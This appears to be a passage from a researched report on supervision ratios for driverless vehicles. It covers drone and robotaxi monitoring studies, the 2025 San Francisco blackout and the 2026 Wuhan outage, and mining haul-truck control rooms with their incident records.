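In one simulation, 12 people, mostly with military or flying experience, each supervised four armed drones. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they were queued for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds when the operator had lost awareness of the situation. Some participants forgot a drone that was circling over its target, and others let one fly into a danger zone without trying to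 redirect it.

Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. The most overloaded participants had software that highlighted future busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are weak evidence, but the experiment shows that a feature meant to help can lower the number of vehicles a person can handle.

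When a robotaxi requests help itself, the assistant doesn't have to notice the problem first, which avoids most of the delay from lost awareness. This is a large part of why assistants can cover many more vehicles than these drone operators could. The advantage disappears when the car doesn't detect the problem.

### How many vehicles can a person watch?

One person can continuously monitor only a limited number of vehicles, even when they never have to fix anything. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people watched three to nine simulated self-driving cars in a model of suburban Coventry. They only had to spot cars that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven.

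The offered-load formula would give the participants in this experiment almost no workload, since another person handled every problem. They still reached their limit at around five to seven cars, far below the ratios for robotaxi assistants, who only answer requests.

It is unclear how well the participants coped with nine cars. The article's abstract says they could manage temporary surges to nine without a significant drop in performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance dropped considerably at nine. An operator planning to give a supervisor extra vehicles while a colleague handles an emergency would need to know which is right.

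The university also reports an average response time of 13 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels about 175 metres in that time, so a supervisor this slow can't prevent an imminent collision. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring, and trained staff might be quicker.

Handing the problem to someone else also lets the supervisor keep watching the other vehicles. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, cites earlier research by Hashimoto and colleagues in noting that if one person supervising N vehicles has to take over one, somebody else may have to look after the other N − 1. A company that advertises 1:10 for continuous monitoring might need a second person on call for every takeover, and its ratio should count that person.

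*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a computed fan-out. Six experienced drone pilots used a mixed-reality headset to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pilots relaunched drones after charging, rerouted them, and took over when one lost its GPS signal. Preliminary trials had suggested that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average. Dividing the first figure by the second, as in Olsen and Wood's version of fan-out (*Fan-out*), gave a best fleet size of about ten.

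| Drones | Points inspected per drone | Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

Judged by output, the prediction of ten drones was about right. Each drone inspected almost as many points in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five. Points per drone dropped in the fleet of 15, but the pilots may not have been the cause, because the fleet had covered about 90 percent of the available points and had few left to inspect.

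Xu and colleagues also measured the pilots' awareness by pausing each mission three times, hiding the display and asking questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The answers were much less accurate with ten drones than with five, although output had hardly changed. An operator that judged its staffing by output alone would miss the loss of awareness until something went wrong. One licensed pilot considered five drones comfortable and ten a stretch, and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The exact scores are uncertain because the study had six participants, but the pilots' ratings of their own awareness fell in the same way.

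The number of vehicles can also change during a shift. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) found that adding a few drones mid-task left workload the same or lower, while removing a few tended to raise it. Adding eight at once made people less accurate. Someone who can manage a constant 12 vehicles may therefore make more mistakes when the number jumps from 4 to 12.

Other work suggests that the number of vehicles matters less than the demands of supervising them. Giolando, Smith and Burgess modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet of highly autonomous delivery drones over a city and found that the number of drones had only a small effect on workload, less than other mental and visual demands of the task. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025) reports research on multi-aircraft operations in which changes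 in workload and performance came mainly from communication requirements rather than the number of aircraft.

These findings fit the offered-load formula, in which extra vehicles add little work if λ × s is tiny. They don't contradict the Coventry experiment, because its participants had to watch every car for trouble.

### Boredom and lapses of attention

A low workload isn't automatically safe. The Coventry participants supervising only three cars tended to micromanage, asking for manual intervention when the car didn't need it. Each unnecessary handover adds to the remote operators' load, so a company that assigns very few vehicles per supervisor out of caution could create extra work.

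Long quiet periods cause the opposite problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements during supervision, describes how automation that very rarely fails turns people into passive observers. When it does fail, they may struggle to understand the cause and choose the right action. Improving the vehicles lowers λ, which appears to allow a higher ratio, but it also gives the supervisor less practice and more time to lose focus.

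None of the formulas above includes a term for declining attention, and it would be hard to add one. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of research on controllers' attention, found no predictive model that researchers had validated on live operational data. Staff who answer requests from a pool are partly protected because each request gives them something to do, whereas someone who watches ten reliable aircraft through the night has no such prompt.

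### When requests come together

All the staffing figures above rest on the assumption that requests arrive independently, meaning that trouble with one vehicle doesn't make trouble with another more likely. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, where the first car to reach it needs help and so do the cars behind. They allow for such clusters by increasing the spare capacity. If the number of simultaneous requests has four times the variance that independence would produce, the second term of the square-root rule doubles. This raises their estimate for New York from 103 people to 122, and the number needed for the invented fleet of 3,000 from 76 to 91.

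That correction is modest because the clusters are small compared with the fleet. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied clusters that grow along with the staff. They had in mind a system that sends each car's problem to many people at once, but the mathematics applies to any burst of requests. With such clusters, the risk of overload doesn't shrink as the operation gets bigger. Staffing has to grow in proportion to the burst, so there is no economy of scale.

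A fallen tree might stop five cars whether the fleet has 50 or 3,000, and the larger team could easily handle them. But a power cut that stops a tenth of all the cars would strain the larger team more. In the fleet of 50, five cars need help and about two of the three assistants are free, so each free assistant has about 2.5 cars to help. In the fleet of 3,000, 300 cars need help and about 16 of the 76 assistants are free, so each has about 19.

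## What happened when many robotaxis needed help at once?

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars there sent requests faster than its remote assistants could answer them. This was correlated demand, in which a single cause makes many vehicles need help at once. It is the best publicly documented case because both the company and the city described it to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Pony.ai's robotaxis in Beijing also stopped together in September 2025, as did Baidu's in Wuhan in March 2026, but for different reasons and with different results.

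### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
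|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are already out, but cars cross the junctions without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | The company starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Emergency dispatchers start phoning Waymo's hotline for first responders |
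| About 5 pm | Requests rise well above the usual volume and answers slow down | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers phone about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | The company suspends rides and tells cars to park or return | The ambulance's staff phone again to ask when help will come |
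| 6 to 8 pm | | Reports of trouble with robotaxis reach their highest level |

The power cut peaked at around 3 pm, according to CBT News, two hours before the surge in requests. Waymo doesn't explain the gap. Nightfall and evening traffic may have made the junctions harder for the software to judge, as the sun sets shortly before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December.

The two accounts differ most about the early afternoon. Waymo reported no notable trouble at dark traffic lights before about 5 pm, but by then firefighters had moved one car and dispatchers had been phoning for two hours. Both could be accurate if the first cars stalled for some other reason, or if a handful of stalled cars didn't stand out in the company's data. Waymo also knows of only two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four and suspects there were more, because its staff had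 more urgent things to do than keep records.

It is also unclear how much pressure from the city influenced Waymo's decision to pause service. The company describes the pause as its own response to the city's advice that residents stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road immediately, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

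### How bad was it?

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the figure counts stops, and 829 cars would reach it by stopping about twice each.

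Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams and erratic drivers. But the count excludes stops shorter than two minutes and doesn't show how long the others lasted. Even if each counted stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

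The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of the blocked vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city's count is much lower than Waymo's partly because few people report a car that hesitates for two or three minutes in a gridlocked city.

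The hotline for first responders failed at the same time as the remote assistance. Dispatchers made 31 calls between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A California law due to take effect by July 2026 would require an answer within 30 seconds, KQED reported. The hotline matters because a company that has lost track of its stalled cars depends on people in the street to learn which ones are blocking an ambulance. It had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

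### Why did the requests pile up?

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks an assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. When a single traffic light fails, a few cars pass it, and each needs a few seconds of an assistant's time. In a large blackout, the same rule can trigger a request from any car at any junction across a third of the city.

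Unlike most of Waymo's requests, these make the car wait at the dark junction for an answer, so a slow reply leaves it stopped in the road.

Stopping in an active lane is not a very safe fallback. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that if a car simply pauses there when a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, not level 4. A level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over, while a level 4 system has to reach a safe state without one.

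Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how long each took to handle. As an illustration, suppose that all 829 cars were in the area at once. The offered load then depends on how often each car needs a check and how long the check takes:

| One request per car every | Requests per hour | People kept busy by 20-second checks | People kept busy by 40-second checks |
|---|---|---|---|
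| 60 minutes | 829 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 4,974 | 28 | 55 |
| 4 minutes | 12,435 | 69 | 138 |
| 3 minutes | 16,580 | 92 | 184 |

If each check took 20 seconds and each car sent a request every three minutes, the requests would occupy 92 people, more than the about 70 assistants that Waymo later reported on duty worldwide. The same fleet with the same software would need only five people if each car sent one request an hour.

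Waymo's figures suggest that the cars can't each have sent a request every three minutes for long. The company says its cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and 829 cars at that rate would send more than twice as many requests in an hour. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had needed a 20-second check, they would have kept only 39 people busy.

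The number of dark junctions therefore probably doesn't explain the backlog by itself. Checks may have taken much longer than 20 seconds on unlit, crowded streets, or cars may have sent several requests at the same junction. Far fewer than 70 people may also have been available, since the same pool serves Waymo's other cities and not every assistant can answer every kind of request.

When the system is close to its limit, the number of free assistants has a large effect on how long cars wait. Suppose each car needs a 40-second check after every ten minutes of driving. With 60 assistants free, most cars would get an answer almost at once. With 35 free, the team could handle about 53 requests a minute, while the cars would send up to 83. The queue would grow until about 270 cars were waiting, for an average of five minutes each. It would then level off, because a waiting car can't reach another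 dark junction and send another request.

The real delays could have been longer than this calculation suggests, because some robotaxis were blocking others, as Smith noticed in pictures from that evening. If two are stuck in a line and an assistant answers the second one first, it still can't move. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warned that they can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

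He was speculating, since Waymo had not yet explained what happened when he wrote most of the piece. He also said the cars might have lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo blamed the volume of requests and didn't mention lost connections in its account to the commission, so it isn't clear whether they contributed.

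### Should Waymo have stopped sooner?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" in an interview reported by Fortune. In his view, the company had too little capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He thought the cars' software hadn't failed. He worried that after an earthquake, thousands of robotaxis could block the road.

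The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo knew by 3 pm that its own facilities had lost power, and the city was already calling. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But Waymo had designed the system to make cars wait for confirmation, and it kept that rule as its fleet grew. Better management that day would have limited the damage, but changing the rule beforehand might have prevented most of it.

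According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told the city that the delay occurred because it did not immediately cancel trips in progress, as its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That aim is reasonable, but the company could have refused new bookings while it completed the existing trips.

Suspending service late also creates a new round of requests when the assistants are furthest behind, because cars sent home must cross more dark junctions to leave a blacked-out district. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports after the suspension. If Waymo had begun sending cars home at 3 pm, when they were still crossing junctions without much help, most of them could have been parked before the surge.

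Extra staff were also hard to find quickly. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company has systems for increasing the number of assistants to match demand. These systems didn't prevent the backlog on 20 December. An extra assistant who needs half an hour to get to a desk can help during a day-long storm, but is much less useful when requests multiply within minutes.

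### Have the fixes worked?

By the end of January 2026 Waymo had made two changes to reduce the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At the March hearing the company said it had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many more people it could bring in.

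Marking the region helps more than the alert because it affects every car at once. In the example with 35 free assistants, cutting requests to a quarter would reduce them from 83 a minute to about 21, well within the team's capacity. The alert only gives managers more time, so its benefit depends on what they do with it.

The drawback is that the cars now cross more dark junctions without an assistant checking the decision. Waymo presumably judged the software good enough, and told the commission that it handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully. But it hasn't published how often an assistant used to stop a car from crossing when it shouldn't. The instruction also might not reach the cars if the power cut takes down the mobile network.

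There seems to be no public account of a later power cut large enough to test these changes. Two other events in San Francisco provide only indirect evidence. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* in the incident register The Machine Record. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, which shows that a car stuck in traffic can't wait indefinitely. The main problem was the traffic jam, which no number of remote assistants could have cleared. But Waymo knew the date of the fireworks in advance, so it could have kept more of its cars away.

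Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November. It said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Reducing the fleet before a storm lowers the number of vehicles that can need help, which is more dependable than finding extra people during the storm. However, it doesn't help with hazards that no one can forecast, such as a substation fire.

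### Wuhan: when the cars can't reach anyone

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt, but videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

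*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. Nobody answered his calls to customer service, and about half an hour passed before an automated voice said the cause was a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of heavy traffic beside the car. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

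The cause is still uncertain. Police said only that there had been a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system rather than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) also suspected the cloud connection, but said a weakness in the algorithms might have triggered the stop. By early September, the service had resumed in some suburban districts and China had lifted a pause on new robotaxi permits, but Baidu had published neither the specific cause nor its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

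If Zhu is right, more remote assistants might not have helped. An assistant can't see through a car's cameras or send it advice without a working connection, whether they supervise one car or 50, so the supervision ratio has no effect on this kind of failure. When calculating the offered load, the handling time for each request is the time it takes to repair the connection.

More staff could still have helped by phone. Another passenger, in an account relayed by FintecDaily, saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After waiting ten, he pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who told him he could leave. Lu's car eventually moved off the main carriageway after its emergency system responded, so at least one car could still drive after some kind of contact. But for a passenger on an elevated road, moving the car out of the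 way matters far more than getting a quick answer by phone.

The cars' own fallback, stopping when the connection fails, caused much of the damage. Stopping is a cautious choice for a single car on a quiet street, where other drivers can go around it, but about 100 cars stopping together, some of them on fast ring roads, create a hazard for everyone else. Zhu argued that the cars should have been able to pull over to the roadside. To do that, each car would have to find a safe place and drive there using only its onboard systems, because remote help may be unavailable when it needs the fallback.

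### Beijing: a hazard with a working fallback

In the Beijing hailstorm, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. The assistant who spent hours checking on them and their passengers told Wong that the work was tense and extremely busy.

The storm created a surge in her workload as sudden as the one in San Francisco, but the cars had already left the traffic before she looked at them, so she could work through them one at a time. If she had 60 cars to check and each took three minutes, the last would have waited three hours at the roadside. Its passengers might have been frightened or angry. But the delay wouldn't have held up an ambulance, whereas in San Francisco a five-minute wait at a junction was enough to block a street.

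Wong's account is weaker evidence than the San Francisco filings. It comes from a single employee and omits the number of cars and how many had stopped in a bad place. Hail is also a relatively easy test of a fallback, because the roads and the mobile network can keep working and a car usually has somewhere to go. In a flood or a traffic jam, pulling over may be no better than stopping in the middle of the road.

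Pony.ai has also had surges in calls from passengers. During a holiday in 2026, its robotaxis made about 3,000 trips over four nights, carrying crowds to nearby transport hubs after concerts in Guangzhou that ended late at night. Many riders had never used a driverless car and pressed the service button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change the destination. The cars needed no more help with driving than on any other night, but an operator that had staffed its desks only for driving problems would have had too few people.

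Doubling the staff would have had very different effects in these cities. In the San Francisco example, going from 35 free assistants to 70 removes almost all of a five-minute wait. In Beijing, a second person would have halved the hours of checking, which would have been easier on passengers but made little difference to safety. In Wuhan, more assistants would not have helped because the connection was dead.

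## How many haul trucks does a mine controller oversee, and what keeps the job manageable?

The mining company Rio Tinto has about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks, which is the firmest published ratio in mining. The controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 km south of the company's iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. When something goes wrong, a mine truck usually stops in the road, as Baidu's cars did in Wuhan, but the road belongs to the mine, which controls who can use it.

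The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reported that Rio Tinto's Perth centre guided more than 360 driverless trucks and that about 84 percent of the company's Pilbara truck fleet was automated. The centre also runs drills and driverless ore trains. Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* reports that the automated share has since passed 90 percent and puts the number of driverless haul trucks worldwide at more than 3,800 by 2025.

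### How the system drives a truck

An autonomous haulage system is the software, positioning and radio network that assigns and drives the trucks. Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* describes a two-part version from the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu. Dispatch tracks the digging and dumping places and gives each truck its next trip, and FrontRunner steers the truck along a mapped route.

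The system keeps trucks apart by giving each one exclusive use of the stretch of road ahead of it. Screens in the cabs of manned vehicles show this stretch as a "permission line", so drivers can see where a truck is about to go. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) studied the records of BHP's Jimblebar mine and found 74 cases in which human truck drivers had failed to give way, but none between driverless trucks.

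Manned vehicles need more precautions, because the system can't steer them. The BBC's reporter entered the driverless area at Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine through a gate, in a car fitted with high-accuracy GPS. The occupants logged on to the system, and a controller confirmed over the radio that the car was visible. The system then drew a virtual bubble around the car, which made trucks slow down or stop if they came near. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort that has it.

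Each truck also has lasers and radar, and stops if they detect an obstacle. At Jimblebar the sensors couldn't distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider or an unequipped vehicle, so people had to clear trucks to continue past harmless objects.

As a last resort, anyone in a vehicle can press an emergency button that halts every driverless truck. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes a case from January 2018 in which lightning struck a truck and a tyre exploded. After an emergency call, all the driverless trucks on site stopped and the mine cleared people from within 400 metres. Many vehicles stopping at once, which was the problem in San Francisco and Wuhan, is a safety measure in a mine, where the main drawback is lost production.

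### What the published ratios count

Firm ratios are scarce. Most come from companies that run or sell these systems, and they count different things.

The BBC doesn't say whether Rio Tinto's figure of 25 trucks per controller counts only controllers on shift or all those it employs. It probably counts only those on shift, because it matches the account of a controller interviewed for Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), who described one controller looking after 25 trucks on average, "with one builder". A builder is a second control-room worker who helps keep the mine's digital map up to date and takes some of the radio calls. If each controller has their own builder, the ratio is 25 trucks to two people, or about 1:13.

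Komatsu's figures are less precise. In 2018 Anthony Cook, an executive at its subsidiary Modular, told Equipment World that a good operator can typically run up to 30 trucks once all the digging and dumping places are in the system. That is an upper limit, and it excludes the work of entering those places, which never ends in a mine where the diggers keep moving. Komatsu's control rooms typically had two operators. Komatsu's *What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?* says a single controller per shift can supervise the entire fleet, but doesn't give a fleet size. Skillings reports one company's claim of about 100 trucks per remote operator, but no mine seems to have confirmed a ratio close to that.

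Neither Caterpillar, the other big manufacturer, nor the Western Australian regulator seems to publish a ratio. For newer fleets there are counts of trucks but not of controllers, so an outsider can't work out the ratio. Evans lists 41 driverless trucks at BHP's South Flank mine and 78 at Roy Hill, which finished converting its fleet in late 2025. Roy Hill's trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

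Automation saves a lot of labour even at 1:13. Komatsu estimates that a manned truck working around the clock needs five drivers, so 25 trucks need 125. If each control-room position also needs five people, the controller and builder positions need ten between them. But the other 115 people don't all leave the payroll. Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation, and that former drivers had become controllers, learned to operate other machines or moved to sites with manned trucks.

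### The people outside the ratio

Greater Nammuldi has more than 50 driverless trucks and about 400 people on site at any one time. At Rio Tinto's ratio, two controllers in Perth would cover 50 trucks. Many of the 400 people would be there even without automation, but the trucks depend on some of them every day.

Field crews go out to trucks that can't continue and drive them away manually or pull them out of the mud. Other workers grade the roads and water them to keep the dust down. Excavator operators load the trucks, and bulldozer drivers clear spilled rock around them. Surveyors have to keep the digital map up to date as the ground changes. At Jimblebar, trucks reversed into heaps of dirt that nobody had added to the map.

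Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that mines that automate need more technicians for networks, sensors and software. Caterpillar supplies a team that works alongside the mine's staff, according to its *Safely boosting your bottom line*. Some mines also have an "in-field builder" who supports the controller from the pit.

A mine's field workers do part of the supervising, unlike a robotaxi company's depot staff. A controller in Perth can't feel that a road has become slippery, so someone at the mine has to report it.

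### Why 25 trucks can be too many

Equipment World's reporter watched two operators on Komatsu's test site in Arizona and found it "kind of boring", which is what the company wants. The job is very different in a working mine. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms at four mining companies in Australia over six years. They seemed orderly to her until she spent five months working as a controller herself.

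On average, running a mine's fleet involved 232 tasks. The controller took part in 122 of them and was responsible for carrying out 52, three times as many as anyone else. With driverless trucks, controllers had to act every few minutes, often while doing something else. Controllers who had worked with both kinds of truck had expected automation to make their job easier, but told Chirgwin that it had made it harder. The controller whom Pascoe interviewed said this was because 40 drivers can think for themselves, but now the controller has to plan the work of every truck.

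Much of the work doesn't depend on how many trucks are running, and the offered-load formula leaves it out. Controllers answer radio calls, let vehicles into the driverless area, and watch the weather and nearby creek levels. They also write reports by hand about things the software has already recorded.

As an invented example, suppose that map changes, radio calls and reports take 30 minutes of every hour, and each truck takes one minute. A controller with 25 trucks is then busy for 55 minutes. Cutting the fleet to 12 trucks would reduce that to 42 minutes, while adding a builder who does half of the general work would reduce it to 40 minutes with all 25 trucks still running. This helps to explain why mines created the builder role as their driverless fleets grew.

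Chirgwin found that there were too few people even with builders. It was not uncommon for a controller to go six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went a whole 12-hour shift. Often nobody was free to take over, so the controller either skipped the break or left the fleet to another controller or a supervisor, who ran it on top of their own work. Chirgwin saw several controllers fall asleep at their desks.

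Her evidence on health is weaker. Of 50 controllers, 38 reported problems such as migraines, poor sleep and weight gain. But she points out that the study can't link these to the job, and she had no comparison group of other shift workers. Some of the control rooms also ran manned trucks, so the workload didn't come only from driverless ones.

The shortage of controllers also affects training. Experienced controllers often waited two or three months for instruction on the new system, and companies were reluctant to release them from their desks because production would drop. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), describes a vicious circle in which the shortage overworks the remaining controllers, who burn out and leave. It also reports that field workers can't tell whether the controller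 is already dealing with someone else, so they radio anyway, and the controller has to ask them to repeat the message later.

So 25 trucks per controller is what mining companies ask of people, and the evidence that people can do it comfortably is poor.

### Are driverless trucks safer?

Rio Tinto counted 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so other differences between countries could explain part of the gap. BHP reports 75 percent fewer collisions at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks.

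The Jimblebar records cover 998 truck incidents between the financial years 2014 and 2018, while the mine was switching to driverless trucks. Manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11 percent fewer. Pascoe and colleagues also report that the rate for the whole mine fell by 91 percent, from 589 in the first year to 51 in the last. Haight and Burgess-Limerick and the Queensland white paper both repeat this figure.

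These figures can't all be right. The paper gives an overall rate of 921 for the period, but the highest rate in any single year is 858, and an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. The yearly and overall rates must be based on different hours or incidents, so the 91 percent figure isn't safe to quote.

The study is also limited to a single mine, which was expanding and changing its roads, procedures and staff at the same time as its trucks. Staff had also filed many driverless incidents as "financial" instead of "safety", so the researchers had to widen their search to find them. Counting only safety reports would have made the driverless trucks look safer than they were.

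The fall in injuries is more convincing. Drivers were hurt in 136 of the incidents with manned trucks, many of them jolted when an excavator dropped rock into the tray behind them. The driverless trucks had no drivers to injure, but three technicians were hurt in incidents involving them.

The kind of incident also changed. In 190 of the 432 driverless cases, the truck drifted out of its lane. Wet or slippery roads were the most common hazard. Stopping is the safe fallback in a mine, but a truck that brakes suddenly may slide out of its lane. Lost connections caused 38 incidents, often because the truck braked at once when it lost the network.

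### What the controller could see when things went wrong

Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 53 incidents involving driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle entered the stretch of road reserved for a truck, and seven of those ended in a collision.

One of the seven happened at Jimblebar in August 2014. A controller directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen showing the truck's path but wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going, and the truck, moving at about 40 km/h, couldn't stop in time. The controller's map probably showed both vehicles, but it couldn't show that the signs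 were missing. Mines later got software that predicts where manned vehicles are heading, so trucks can slow down earlier.

A near miss in December 2019 began when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and two trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't move by themselves, so two operators went to drive them away manually. In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby manned vehicles had lost their connections, and the system was keeping the trucks out of the bubbles around those vehicles.

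Someone then gave the instruction to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last vehicle was deactivated, the last bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and set off to finish their previous task. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* explains that the trucks were in "exception mode", which meant they had stopped but would move again once the cause of the stop cleared. They were unsafe to approach because they had not been suspended. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators didn't notice them. The control room may well have had the same information, since the trucks were still connected, but the regulator doesn't describe what was on the controller's screen. The controller probably couldn't see the people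 on foot, because only vehicles have bubbles and the trucks' sensors didn't detect anyone about to board.

More attentive supervision might have prevented this, but a better design would not have relied on it. These trucks could move again as soon as someone switched off a different vehicle. A truck that stops near a fault should stay stopped until a person deliberately releases it.

Recovering a truck also caused trouble in October 2018, when a worker restarted a stopped truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing one. Every part of the system had worked as designed, but for a short time after the restart the truck wasn't broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of this. The controller presumably couldn't see the danger either, because the map relies on those broadcasts.

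Controllers can't see when a road is wet, either. In March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty truck slid out of its lane and hit a loaded one. The mine's water carts have also made ramps slippery enough for trucks to slide. A controller can set a lower speed limit for a wet stretch, but only after learning that it is wet. Human drivers used to slow down on their own and warn each other over the radio.

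In May 2019, a trainee at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, was supervising three semi-automatic bulldozers. While the trainee was looking for a fault in one, another reversed into a manned excavator and kept pushing against it, stopping 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator's driver was unhurt. The trainee had missed information that was on the screen. Four camera views of the selected bulldozer took up most of the workstation's display, and the other bulldozers appeared in a small side panel. No collision avoidance system was running.

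These bulldozers need much more help than haul trucks. The operator has to drive the first push remotely and reconnect after at most 12 passes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick saw one operator supervising up to four bulldozers, a sixth of the number of trucks a controller oversees in the same industry with similar screens.

The Wilpinjong trainee had only three machines to watch and still failed to notice a collision. A controller with 25 trucks can't be the main protection against collisions, and the ratio is workable only because the reserved roads and the bubbles normally prevent them.

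### What the mine gains by owning the road

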